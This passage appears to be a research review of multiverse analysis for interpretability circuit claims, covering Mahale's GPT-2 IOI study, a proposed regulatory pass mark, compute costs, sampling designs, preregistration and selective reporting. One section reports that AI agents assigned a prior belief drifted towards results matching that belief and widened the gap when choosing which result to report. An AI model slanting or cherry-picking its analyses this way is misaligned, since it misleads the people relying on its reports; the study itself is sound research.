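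The sampling of prompts may be responsible. Each of the five seeds selects its own sample, and Mahale does not state whether the answers compared across seeds were to the same prompts. If they were not, about four fifths of the comparisons paired answers to unrelated prompts, which would push kappa towards zero whatever the circuits did. Scoring every circuit on one shared set of prompts, then reporting kappa only for the circuits that perform well, would resolve both problems.

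Different mechanisms remain possible. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites work on large language models that found structurally different but faithful circuits for the same task. But a large part of Mahale's evidence comes from circuits that, unlike these, do not work.

The third preregistered result has a similar weakness. The conclusions disagree for 73 percent of pairs, while the circuits' answers differ on only 40 percent of prompts, and this gap of 0.33 easily passes the test. With circuit size held fixed, however, the gap is below 0.10 at six of the ten sizes and negative at five of those. Mahale reports this and attributes the pooled gap to circuits of 500 to 2,000 connections. For most sizes, then, the study does not support the idea that analysts' conclusions vary much more than their circuits' behaviour.

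### One author and one model

One person designed the grid, wrote the claim map, ran the searches and analysed the results. The raw results and a script that recomputes the main figures help catch arithmetic errors, but not a questionable choice in the claim map. Mahale also has an interest in the subject, because Glassbox drafts Annex IV documentation from circuit analyses, a process its page describes as patent-pending. That interest does not obviously favour the result, which counts against such documentation, but a rule requiring providers to measure stability could create demand for tools that do so.

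The study covers only GPT-2 small and IOI. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, with three seeds instead of five. That makes 7 × 22 × 2 × 3 = 924 search runs, or 792 if the same objective crashes again. None had run when the August paper appeared. Mahale has defined in advance what would count as a successful replication and promises to report the outcome either way.

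*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that the algorithms behind several tasks, and the types of component involved, tend to recur in models of different sizes. But circuit size grew with model size and could fluctuate considerably during training, even when the algorithm stayed the same. Since circuit size strongly affects Mahale's conclusions, the flip rate could be different on Pythia even if Pythia solves IOI the same way as GPT-2. Testing a second model also cannot show whether the result holds for another task.

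### A pass mark for regulatory files

Mahale proposes that a provider should be allowed to file a circuit claim only if enough of the multiverse agrees with it. With $\pi^*$ as the modal share and $\alpha$ as the tolerated share of disagreement, the claim is "filable" if

$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

The provider would follow five steps:

1. Declare the axes and levels that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each level.
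2. Publish the claim map as code that always gives the same conclusion for the same circuit.
3. Run the multiverse and compute the modal share and the flip rate.
4. Compare the modal share with the tolerance.
5. Report both numbers, the discards for each level, and a breakdown of any pooled figure.

The tolerances in the August plan were 5, 10 and 20 percent, so even the loosest required a modal share of 0.80. The main claim failed with a share of 0.41, and the other five versions of the statement also failed, with shares from 0.41 to 0.73.

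The rule is practical because a regulator would only have to check how far the answer depends on the ablation method, without deciding which method is correct. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, give a general reason for such a check: if an effect is sensitive to defensible changes in the analysis, it is less replicable across studies.

But the rule measures agreement between specifications, which can agree on a false claim. It weights every specification equally, so it assumes that the declared levels are about equally credible and that none is a near-copy of another. It also assumes that the provider will declare the contentious levels as well as the convenient ones. That is a strong assumption, because the provider may be assessing its own system. According to Glassbox's legal notes, providers can do this for some high-risk systems, while others need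 an outside assessor.

Analysts can also choose how to treat discarded specifications. The modal share is calculated only from specifications that gave a conclusion, so a strict admission rule can raise it by removing circuits that support other conclusions. If the 8,279 discarded specifications were counted as failures to support the main claim, that claim's share would fall from 41 to 20 percent.

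A provider could also pass by making an almost trivial claim. If the declared multiverse contained only circuits of 10,000 connections, all 2,067 of Mahale's would agree and the modal share would be 1. Random circuits of that size would pass too. The fifth step would show that the claim holds only for very large circuits, but none of the steps requires a comparison with random ones. Requiring that comparison, and requiring each circuit to perform the task, would close the most obvious gaps.

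Even a claim that passed would supply only a small part of the required documentation. The checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) also covers the system's intended purpose, its provider, and its relation to earlier versions. The provider must prepare the documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. If a new version changes the model, a circuit claim about the old one needs retesting, which under Mahale's rule means rerunning the multiverse.

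## What a multiverse costs and how to make it smaller

Rerunning a multiverse for every new version of a model could take minutes or months, depending on which axes it varies. Each extra level multiplies the number of specifications, but some of them take almost no extra compute. Mahale got twelve specifications from each search by applying four metrics and three thresholds to it. A fifth metric would have added thousands of specifications without any new searches, while one more ablation method could have required 280 new searches.

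| Axis | What an extra level requires |
|---|---|
| Size threshold, tie-breaking rule, claim map | Recalculation from saved scores |
| Metric for judging a finished circuit | Recalculation from saved outputs, or one more test of each circuit |
| Search objective, ablation value, corrupted prompts, template, prompt sample | A new search |
| Dictionary width, sparsity or seed | Training a new dictionary |
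| Model seed | Training a new model |

Adding a metric takes more compute if the search itself uses it. Gradient-based searches measure how sensitive the metric is to each activation, so every new metric needs new gradients.

### The price of exact scores

A forward pass is one run of the model on one prompt. Méloux and colleagues put the cost of scoring every connection exactly at two forward passes per connection per prompt. For GPT-2 small, with 32,491 connections and 100 prompts, one search takes

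$$2 \times 32{,}491 \times 100 = 6{,}498{,}200$$

forward passes. One pass in each pair is the run with the connection patched, and the other is the clean run. The clean run is the same for every connection, so an analyst who saves it needs only about 3.25 million passes. If a graphics processor handles 1,000 short prompts a second, that takes 54 minutes, and a thousand such searches take 38 days. Because of the cost, Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores only for GPT-2 small.

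Edge attribution patching estimates all the scores at once. For each prompt, it needs a clean run, a corrupted run and one backward pass to compute the gradients. A backward pass takes about as long as two forward passes, so 100 prompts take about as long as 400 forward passes. At the same speed, a thousand searches take about seven minutes.

Gradient estimates are noisier than exact scores. If their standard deviation is twice as large relative to the mean, the analyst needs four times as many prompts for the same relative precision. Exact scoring would still take about 2,000 times as much compute. But more prompts do not correct the systematic error that can arise because the method treats the network's response as linear. A reasonable compromise is to run the whole grid with gradients and then score some connections exactly. Checking 500 connections on 100 prompts takes about 50,000 passes.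 The 500 should include connections near the cut-off and a random selection of low-scoring ones, since the gradient method may have missed important connections.

Training dictionaries takes much more compute. Each of the SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on Pythia-160M saw 8 billion tokens. An IOI prompt has about 15 tokens, so even the 6.5 million passes above process only about 100 million. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that training Gemma Scope, a suite of more than 400 SAEs, took about 15 percent of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. It also had to store about 20 pebibytes (over 20 million gigabytes) of activations. Every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so adding a second seed across the suite would take about as much compute again. Most teams will therefore vary dictionaries only where someone has already published several.

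### Running shared steps once

Specifications that differ only in a late choice can share all the earlier work. Sarma, Kale and colleagues (2023), in *multiverse*, describe a software package for the language R that does this automatically. It arranges the analysis as a tree, with a new layer of branches at each choice, and runs each branch once. With $m$ axes of $n$ levels each, running every specification separately takes $m n^m$ steps. The tree takes

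$$n + n^2 + \dots + n^m = \frac{n^{m+1} - n}{n - 1}.$$

For seven axes with three levels each, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 specifications. Running them separately takes 15,309 steps, while the tree takes 3,279.

This comparison assumes that every step takes the same amount of compute, so it understates the saving when the early steps take the most. If the first of the seven choices is which dictionary to train, an analyst using the tree trains three dictionaries, while one who starts from scratch for each combination of choices trains 2,187.

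Short et al. recommend splitting the analysis into separate modules and running them in parallel, and they list software that helps:

| Tool | Language | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Boba | Any | Writes a separate script for each specification and displays the results |
| multiverse | R | Lets the analyst mark alternatives inside ordinary code, and shares steps |
| mverse | R | Offers a simpler but less flexible version of multiverse for students |
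| specr | R | Varies regression models and plots specification curves |
| Multiverse Sampling Tool | Python | Picks a sample when the full set is too large to run |

Their list includes tools for brain imaging and fear research, but none for neural networks. Boba is probably the easiest to adapt because it works with Python, the language of most interpretability code. It runs each analysis as a separate script, which makes errors easy to reproduce but repeats shared work unless the analyst saves intermediate results.

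### Running part of the grid

The smallest design starts from one baseline specification and changes one axis at a time. If axis $i$ has $\ell_i$ levels, this takes $1 + \sum_i(\ell_i - 1)$ specifications, which is 15 instead of 2,187 for the seven axes above. It shows how each choice affects the baseline result, but not how choices interact. The hurricane estimates turned negative only with an unusual combination of levels, so a one-at-a-time design could easily have missed every negative result. In Mahale's study, the combination of ablation method and corrupted prompts explained far more of the variation in circuit size than the ablation method alone.

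A fractional design changes several axes together in a balanced pattern. Suppose a critic wants to vary three choices with two levels each, but can afford only four of the eight combinations:

| Specification | Ablation | Template | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mean | A | Logit difference |
| 2 | Mean | B | Probability |
| 3 | Resample | A | Probability |
| 4 | Resample | B | Logit difference |

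Every level appears twice, and every pair of levels from different axes appears once, so the critic can estimate the effect of each axis by comparing two specifications with the other two. However, the critic can't distinguish some explanations from each other. Suppose a head looks important only when mean ablation is used with template A or resample ablation with template B, whatever the metric. The two specifications with those combinations are also the two that use logit difference, so the critic would wrongly attribute the head's apparent importance to the metric.

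Running a larger fraction of the grid reduces this confusion. With seven two-level axes, the full grid has 128 specifications. Eight of them are enough to estimate the effect of each axis if no axes interact, and sixteen can keep those effects separate from any interaction between two axes.

### Drawing a sample

A random sample is better for estimating summaries of the whole grid, such as the modal share or the flip rate. If 40 percent of a large multiverse supports a conclusion, a random sample of 400 specifications will usually give an estimate within 5 percentage points of that figure. The same sample has about a 13 percent chance of missing a conclusion that only one specification in 200 supports, which matters to anyone who reads the multiverse as a list of possible answers.

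Random sampling can also save less computing than it seems to. If 1,000 searches each supply twelve specifications, a random 5 percent of the specifications is 600, but they come from about 460 different searches, so the analyst still has to run nearly half the searches. Drawing 50 searches at random and using all twelve specifications from each also gives 600, while running only 5 percent of the searches. Those 600 are less informative because specifications from the same search tend to agree, but the analyst can use some of the saved computing to run more searches.

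Short, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in a Large EEG Multiverse?*, compared sampling methods on a multiverse small enough to run in full. They used 528 ways of processing EEG recordings to predict people's extraversion from their brain's response during an emotion task. They then selected 26 of these (5 percent) using random sampling, stratified sampling (which draws from each of several groups) and active learning (in which a statistical model uses the results so far to choose what to run next). The samples differed in how well they represented the full distribution of model fits, and active learning came closest to the median of the full multiverse.

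Chance would produce some of that difference, because the median of 26 random specifications can easily fall anywhere from about the 30th to the 70th percentile of the full set. A sample that matches the median may also miss the extremes, which matter more to a critic. The result is good evidence that 26 specifications are too few to represent a multiverse reliably, but weaker evidence that active learning is the best method in general.

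Active learning relies on similar analyses giving similar results. Dafflon and colleagues (2022), in *A guided multiverse study of neuroimaging analyses*, placed analyses on a low-dimensional map of how they relate, then used active learning to approximate the full set of results on two brain-imaging data sets, one for predicting age and the other for identifying autism. For circuits, an analyst could build such a map from the connection scores on a few prompts. Active learning should then select the specifications whose predicted results are most uncertain. Selecting for the highest faithfulness instead will oversample successful analyses and make the claim seem more stable than it is.

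### Screening out axes

A small trial can show which axes are worth varying in full. Short et al. recommend measuring how similar the data are after different processing choices, because the overlap shows which decisions hardly matter. Later studies with limited resources can then concentrate on the other decisions. Fixing a five-level axis at one level removes four fifths of the specifications.

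Before fixing an axis, the analyst should compare specifications that differ only on that axis, in several parts of the grid. Mahale's figure for random seeds does not come from such a comparison. Even when the comparison supports fixing an axis, it does so only for the one claim and one model tested.

Results from small models may not hold in larger ones. Circuits found from resampled data were much less stable in Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 small, and Méloux and colleagues conclude that finding reliable circuits gets harder in more capable models. A choice of prompt sample that seems harmless in GPT-2 small may therefore still matter in Llama. Dropping an axis that matters is a worse error than keeping an unnecessary one, which only adds computing time.

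Screening on a few prompts can also miss real effects. Given the variation that Méloux and colleagues found in exact scores, an average over 10 prompts has a standard error of about 16 percent, which could hide an effect of 10 percent. Using the same prompts for every level helps because much of the noise then cancels out.

Testing only the two ends of a numerical axis can also miss what happens between them. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts with nine strengths of random noise, from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2.

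### The work that computers don't do

The analyst has to justify every level, so seven axes of three levels require 21 justifications. The analyst may also have to check up to 189 pairs of levels from different axes, because two sensible options may not make sense together. For example, Short et al. note that a strict rule for removing outliers may be fine alone but not in a small sample with a complex model. They suggest finding options through a systematic literature review, a panel of experts, or independent teams that each propose one analysis. The analyst should also record which combinations they rejected and why.

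Analysts may leave an option out of a multiverse because it is hard to set up. Sarma and colleagues interviewed three researchers who had used their package. One, who was studying alcohol and inflammation with about 1,000 specifications, left out a type of regression because it was complicated to set up even once. Sarma and colleagues suspect that combining it with a multiverse took too much mental effort. Any multiverse probably has similar gaps, and readers cannot see them unless the analyst reports them.

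Debugging failed runs also takes time. Another of the three researchers, with about 1,200 specifications, got so many error messages that it was hard to find the source of a problem. This researcher solved it by adding one choice at a time and copying a single failing analysis into its own file. The third had two million specifications, which would take 23 days to run at one second each, and resorted to printing intermediate values to find mistakes.

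In a circuit study, a bug in one ablation method can remove every specification that uses that method and leave the others untouched. The analyst should therefore count failures by level. The analyst should also separate programs that crashed from analyses that ran correctly but found no adequate circuit, since only the second kind is evidence about the model.

### Analyses written by AI agents

AI agents that write and run code can take over much of this work. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) first tested how an agent's assigned beliefs affect its analysis. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. Agents working on the same question had the same data and instructions, apart from a short paragraph that assigned a prior belief.

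One question was whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Agents with pro- and anti-immigration beliefs reported effects that differed by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.028 for human researchers with opposing views. The two groups of agents got almost identical results in the first round. The gap grew as they explored, and grew again when they chose which result to report.

Miao and colleagues turned this into a method for building a multiverse, which they call Agentic Bootstrap. They added agents with no assigned belief, recorded every specification that any agent tried, and had other agents check each one for major errors. For the immigration question, the method produced more than 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed. The estimated effect was negative in 71 percent of them. The whole set cost about $100, or 1.6 cents per specification.

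They then asked how unusual a reported result is compared with this set. Their m-value is twice the share of specifications at least as far out on the same side:

$$m = 2\min\{\text{share} \le t_0,\ \text{share} \ge t_0\},$$

where $t_0$ is the reported result. If 1 percent of the specifications give a result as high or higher, m is 0.02. When Miao and colleagues applied this to 897 results from human teams, 13.5 percent had an m-value below 0.05, although only 5 percent would if the human results were typical of the set. They see this as a sign of selective reporting.

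Another explanation is that people and agents use different methods. About a fifth of the human results came from methods that no agent had tried, so some of them could be extreme for that reason. The 4,392 specifications also carry less information than the same number of independent ones would, because each agent built on its own earlier rounds. Miao and colleagues' proof that the m-value can be estimated accurately applies to independent analyses, so it doesn't cover these. Still, when the set was rebuilt with a different company's agent and model, the human results ranked in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93).

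The error check decides which specifications count, so it matters as much as the agents. In a separate test, three human experts read each of 40 final reports by the agents, and the majority found no major error in 31. But the experts agreed only weakly with one another, at 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The AI reviewer matched the majority on 28 of the 40 reports.

### Reading what the agents wrote

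*ForkSCOPE* presents a way to work out what hundreds of generated analyses did. Language models extract every decision from the code, group equivalent decisions into options (levels), and group competing options into forks (axes). A human supervises and settles unclear cases. The test used 204 analyses by AI agents and 19 by human teams, all on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin.

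The 223 analyses contained 3,946 decisions, which ForkSCOPE reduced to 777 options at 317 forks. Only 17 forks were seriously contested and reached by at least a quarter of the analyses. The AI reports covered about 64 percent of the decisions and the human reports about 53 percent, so someone who builds a multiverse from published descriptions instead of the code will miss many axes.

The contested forks are natural candidates for a smaller multiverse, but in analyses left out of the fitting, they accounted for 26 percent of the variation in whether an analysis supported the claim and only 3 percent of the variation in the estimated effect. These are correlations, since nobody assigned the choices at random, so an analyst would still have to vary the 17 forks deliberately to find out which ones change the answer.

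Organising the 223 analyses took 2,273 calls to language models and cost $804, or about $3.60 per analysis. An agent run in Miao and colleagues' study, with about 100 specifications, cost $1.68. The two studies did different things, but the comparison supports ForkSCOPE's argument that reading analyses has become a bigger obstacle than producing them. The map is also not exact, since running the last grouping step ten times on the same inputs gave between about 281 and 317 forks. However, a complete rebuild reproduced all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached.

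Neither study examined a neural network. An agent can fit thousands of regressions for $100 partly because each one runs in seconds. It could write the code to train thousands of SAEs almost as cheaply, but the training itself would cost as much as before. In interpretability research, agents are likely to help most with listing options, writing code and tracing errors, and least with axes that require new training.

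### When a multiverse is nearly free

Jessica Hullman (2026), in *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, asks how much more readers would learn from the average paper if an AI agent could produce a multiverse for it with almost no effort. She thinks agents can basically do this already, but doubts that easier computation resolves the hard decisions. Researchers who cannot agree on one analysis have no particular reason to agree on a list of analyses.

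Hullman also wonders how routine multiverse analyses would affect peer review. Reviewers might become better informed, or they might reject original work in favour of safe, incremental results. The second outcome seems a real risk for interpretability, where a new method may give different results from older ones because it measures something they miss. If a reviewer's agent automatically adds every older method to the multiverse, the new result will look fragile even if it is right. The reviewer would still have to judge whether the older methods test the same claim, and running more of them does not help the reviewer decide.

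## How far it protects against selective reporting

A researcher who can easily run thousands of specifications can also search them for a preferred answer. Publishing a multiverse makes that search harder to hide, but the researcher still decides which specifications it includes.

### Indirect evidence from interpretability

No one seems to have directly measured selective reporting in interpretability. Doing so would require comparing everything that teams ran with what they published, for instance by collecting their experiment logs. The existing evidence covers how much researchers disclose and how easily someone could find a wanted result by searching.

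In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether ten papers, including those that introduced the IOI circuit and the ACDC algorithm, stated their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for an experiment to support a causal claim. For example, when patching an attention head changes the output, the usual conclusion assumes that the change travelled along the pathway under study. If the patch instead activated a parallel circuit that is normally dormant, the effect is real but doesn't show how the model usually does the task.

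| What Lin and Liu looked for | Result in ten papers |
|---|---|
| A section that lists the assumptions | None had one; 6 discussed some assumptions, 4 stated none |
| A test that could show an assumption to be false | None had one; 3 had a partial sensitivity analysis |
| A score such as faithfulness offered as causal support, with no separate statement of assumptions | 5 did this, 3 did it partly, 2 did not |

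The two papers that avoided the last problem were both critiques of existing methods.

Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers using only titles, abstracts and publication details, and they often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (kappa = 0.26). Lin and Liu stress that none of the 30 papers has a section on assumptions, but abstracts don't show whether a paper has one. The first audit, which searched the main text, is better evidence that some well-known papers leave their assumptions largely unstated.

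Poor disclosure is also a separate problem from selective reporting. A team can state every assumption and still publish only the best of fifty runs, and a team that states no assumptions may have run only one analysis.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, gives a reason to expect selective reporting where nobody has measured it. The risk depends on how many defensible choices a study offers and how expensive each extra attempt is. Experiments on people offer many choices but are expensive to rerun. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are inexpensive to rerun, but they fix the test data and the metric. Behavioural experiments on language models, Vaccaro's own subject, offer many choices and are inexpensive to rerun. The same seems true of circuit analysis in small models.

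### Searching for a wanted explanation

Sharma, Redyuk and colleagues (2024), in *X Hacking*, measured how easily an analyst could get a chosen explanation out of ordinary machine-learning models. They use "X-hacking" to mean searching through accurate models until one has the explanation the analyst wants. Their models predicted a yes-or-no outcome from tables of data, and the explanations were SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the input features.

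They tested 23 public data sets:

1. They trained a baseline model with default settings and noted its most important feature.
2. For an hour, they ran a program that automatically tries other models and settings.
3. Among the models that were more accurate than the baseline, they counted those in which the feature had dropped out of the top three.

In about a third of the data sets, none of the more accurate models demoted the feature, while in a similar share almost all of them did. The exact success rate is uncertain because the caption of the results chart describes a looser criterion that only requires the top feature to change.

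The direction of an effect could also change. In heart disease data, several models that beat the baseline reversed the estimated effect of height. An analyst could publish one of these models as evidence that height protects the heart and leave out those that showed a positive effect or none.

A more determined analyst could build the preference into the search. Sharma and colleagues propose scoring each model $m$ by

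$$Q(m) = -\operatorname{sgn}\!\big(X_{\text{best}}(v)\big)\,\lambda\,X_m(v) + \text{perf}(m) - \mu\,\text{obv}(m),$$

where $X_m(v)$ is the SHAP value of feature $v$ in model $m$, and $X_{\text{best}}(v)$ is its value in the most accurate model. The first term rewards models in which the feature has the opposite effect. The others reward accuracy and penalise models that would look suspicious to a reviewer. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the trade-off. With $\lambda = 0.2$, moving a SHAP value from 1 to 0 is worth as much as raising accuracy from 0.7 to 0.9.

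In a simulation, this kind of search could reverse a feature's effect without losing accuracy if other features carried the same information. It failed for a feature whose information no other feature carried.

Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has done this in practice. Their experiment also differs from most interpretability research, where the network is fixed and the analyst chooses among methods. The nearest equivalent would be to extract many circuits, keep those that pass a faithfulness threshold, and report one that contains a favoured head. Redundant pathways in a network could make such a circuit easier to find, as redundant features did in the simulation, but nobody appears to have measured how often this would succeed.

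In the data sets where almost every better model demoted the feature, an honest analyst who fitted just one of those models, without any search, would also have reported a different explanation from the baseline. A reader who sees a single result cannot distinguish this ordinary variation from deliberate selection. Sharma and colleagues suggest that reviewers run their own range of models and check whether the published explanation lies in the extreme tail. Miao and colleagues later applied a similar test to human analysts.

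### What analysts can still leave out

A multiverse protects most against selective reporting when the alternative is a single favourable analysis, as in the fertility study. But Steegen et al., who ran that multiverse, were critics with no stake in the result. Researchers who build a multiverse for their own claim have more reason to leave out unfavourable analyses.

Leaving out one level can make a conclusion look much more robust. In the invented case of the attention head, 7 of the 12 specifications led to the conclusion "helps". If the analyst drops template 3 before publishing, 7 of the remaining 8 do. The modal share rises from 0.58 to 0.88, and the flip rate falls from 0.62 to 0.25. Every result in the smaller curve is correct, and a reader can't tell that a template is missing.

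Vaccaro gives an example from a study of whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The study's 2,430 specifications varied the model family, prompt, questions and treatment of outliers, among other things. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could pick three models from different families that all showed human-like anchoring and present them as a robustness check. Vaccaro calls this an illusion of robustness, because the agreement comes from how the researcher chose the models.

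An analyst can also withhold the whole multiverse. Rohrer and colleagues expect this to happen as it does with ordinary robustness checks, where researchers omit the ones that don't support their conclusion. Suppose 100 teams each run a multiverse, and 60 find that it supports their claim. If those 60 publish it and the other 40 publish only their best single analysis, every published multiverse will support its team's claim. A pass mark such as Mahale's rule for regulatory filings would give analysts more reason to withhold a multiverse that fails.

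A large multiverse can also discourage criticism. Rohrer and colleagues point out that criticizing even one analysis coherently takes effort, and that hundreds of analyses may each have a different weakness. A reader who cannot check them all may be impressed by the number.

### Two curves from the same surveys

Even when researchers publish every specification they ran, another team can choose a different set and reach the opposite conclusion. In the dispute over adolescents and digital technology, Orben and Przybylski found median associations between technology use and well-being of −0.01 to −0.04. At −0.04, a teenager whose technology use is one standard deviation above average has well-being about 0.04 standard deviations below average. Some harmless habits, such as eating potatoes, had stronger links with well-being, and they concluded that the association with technology use was too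 small to matter in practice.

Twenge and colleagues used the same surveys but examined particular activities separately instead of combining them. They found a substantial negative association for girls' use of social media.

Both findings can be true. A multiverse might cover five online activities, each analysed separately for girls and boys. If social media has a strong link with girls' well-being and the other nine combinations show no link, the median is zero. That median is accurate but would badly mislead someone who wants to know about girls and social media. The two teams disagreed partly about which question to ask, so their dispute is also a case of mixed estimands.

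The curves made the source of the dispute easier to find, though they did not settle it. Because both teams published their specifications, readers can see that the result depends on which activity and which group of teenagers are analysed, and can decide which question interests them. They would have learned much less from two single analyses with different results. A similar dispute could easily arise over a circuit if one team pooled both name orders in the IOI task and another reported them separately.

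### When every specification shares a flaw

A complete, honestly reported multiverse whose specifications all agree can still mislead if they share a flaw. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with a well-known brain-imaging demonstration. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal appeared to track the task. The analysis had tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

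Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its trained weights with random ones. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in the activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance on sentences it was not trained on.

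A probe can succeed on a network with random weights because those weights don't erase the input. "Wonderful" and "terrible" enter the network as different numbers and usually still differ when they leave it, so a probe can learn to tell them apart. The activations therefore contain information about sentiment, but the probe's success doesn't show that a network learned to represent sentiment during training.

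Méloux and colleagues cite similar findings for other methods. Researchers have found apparently interpretable SAE features in untrained transformers, and circuits in random networks. Researchers have also proved that existing causal abstraction methods, which match a network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm, can in general produce explanations for random networks.

Suppose an analyst claims that a model learned to represent sentiment, and tests this with four layers, three classifiers and five sets of reviews. If all 60 specifications succeed, the modal share is 1 and the flip rate is 0. But all 60 might also succeed on a random network. Varying the layer or the classifier cannot reveal this, because every specification assumes that a successful probe is evidence of learning.

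Méloux and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on a network with the same architecture and random weights. For probes, they report that this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. An analyst can extend it to a multiverse by running every specification on both networks and plotting the difference. The comparison doesn't suit a claim that certain information is merely present in the activations, because success on a random network doesn't refute that claim.

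Méloux and colleagues call this test a very low bar, and a method can pass it and still mislead. Lin and Liu describe an example from a study by Makelov and colleagues, who patched along a single direction in a model's activations. Patching the direction that seemed to represent a feature changed the behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it, so the first result did not show that the behaviour depended on the feature's direction. A multiverse that varied the prompts and the metric but always patched the first direction could have produced the expected result every time.

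### What other safeguards catch

Other safeguards have different blind spots, so they work better as additions to a multiverse than as replacements:

| Safeguard | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiverse | Dependence on the listed choices | Unlisted choices and shared flaws | Computing, and a reason for every level |
| Preregistration | Choices made after seeing the results | Searches before registration, and dependence on the registered choices | Planning, and less freedom to improve the analysis |
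| Bootstrap stability | Dependence on the particular prompts | Dependence on any other choice | Many repeated searches |
| Independent analysts | Choices the first team did not think of | Flaws common to the whole field | Skilled people's time |
| External audit | Missing baselines and, with access to logs, unreported runs | Anything the team conceals from the auditor | Reviewers, and standards they can agree on |

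Vaccaro notes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than others, as expected if preregistration reduces selection. Researchers can also preregister a whole multiverse by listing the models, prompts and settings, along with a rule for combining the results. That would have prevented the analyst from quietly dropping template 3, and a public registration would make a withheld multiverse easier to notice.

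The obvious way to cheat is to try many analyses first and then register the one that worked. Vaccaro's template therefore requires researchers to report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and whether those trials shaped the hypothesis. Researchers can lie about this, but a dated record makes lying riskier. Mahale's disclosure of a six-run trial is the kind of statement the template requires.

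Horton and colleagues (2023) object that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes a hidden search more likely, so preregistration is more useful. This is convincing about researchers' motives, but cheap experiments also make it harder to verify that registration came before the results. Survey researchers can't analyse answers they haven't collected, but GPT-2 has been public since 2019, so anyone could run the full analysis the day before registering it. A stronger design would withhold some of the evidence until after registration, for instance by having another team write the test prompts or choose the second model then.

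Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report a range of plausible explanations instead of a single one, as a clinical trial reports a confidence interval. For circuits, a simple version is to report the bootstrap overlap for which Méloux, Portet and Peyrard proposed the 0.8 threshold.

Resampling the prompts is a good test for sampling noise but a weak one for selective reporting. An analyst who tried twenty methods and kept one can still report excellent stability for that one, because only the prompts change. Resampling can also fail to detect the dead-salmon problem, since a probe that works on a random network may work on every resample.

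In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) asked independent analysts to retest one claim from each of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. At least five analysts received each claim, along with the data and the original paper, and used whatever method they thought best. Altogether, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

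| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reanalyses that reached the original conclusion | 74% |
| Reanalyses that found no effect or were inconclusive | 24% |
| Reanalyses that found the opposite effect | 2% |
| Claims that every reanalyst supported | 34% |
| Claims that more than half of the reanalysts supported | 80% |
| Effect sizes within 0.05 standard deviations of the original | 34% |
| Effect sizes within 0.20 standard deviations of the original | 57% |

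The 74 percent and the first 34 percent are compatible, because all five reanalyses are much less likely to agree than any one of them. If each reanalysis independently had a 74 percent chance of agreeing, all five would agree for about 22 percent of claims. The actual figure, 34 percent, is higher, so some claims are more robust than others, and the disagreement is concentrated in the less robust ones.

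Effects also tended to be smaller in the reanalyses, averaging 0.49 standard deviations compared with 0.73 in the original studies (medians 0.35 and 0.43). Aczel and colleagues say the original researchers may have favoured large effects, the reanalysts may have favoured small ones, or both. They expect preregistration to reduce this gap but do little about the spread in results among analysts.

The agreement rates may be too high because the analysts had read the original paper, which could have steered them towards its method, and because the project excluded studies whose results failed an initial attempt to reproduce them. But the rates could also be too low, since some analysts may have wanted to find something new and some reanalyses may have been worse than the original. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise higher did not agree with the original results more often, so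 inexperience probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

None of these studies was about neural networks, so the percentages do not apply to interpretability claims. Conclusions had unanimous support in nearly half of the experiments but less than a third of the observational studies. Aczel and colleagues suspect this is because experiments leave analysts fewer choices. Circuit studies are experiments too, but they leave analysts many choices, so the higher figure is no reason to be confident in their conclusions.

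Interpretability has had at least one similar disagreement by accident. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that gave conflicting accounts of how small networks learn group operations, a generalisation of ordinary arithmetic. A third paper, in 2025, found that both were partly right and that their different methods had prevented a direct comparison. A multiverse analysis by either of the first two teams could easily have missed the other team's explanation.

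Recruiting five analysts for every circuit claim would be too expensive. For important findings, Aczel and colleagues suggest a short robustness report in which independent analysts summarise the results of a few well-motivated alternative analyses. AI agents could supply more analyses at little cost, but agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake.

Lan and colleagues propose a permanent public platform for checking interpretability research. Researchers would use it to post replications, criticisms, negative results and partial results that don't amount to a paper, and would turn recurring lessons into guidelines that anyone can challenge. One draft guideline, meant to prevent cherry-picking, is to test on random or complete samples of the data and report the failures. Another is to run the method on a null baseline, such as a model with shuffled weights, to check whether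 it produces seemingly meaningful results when there is nothing to find.

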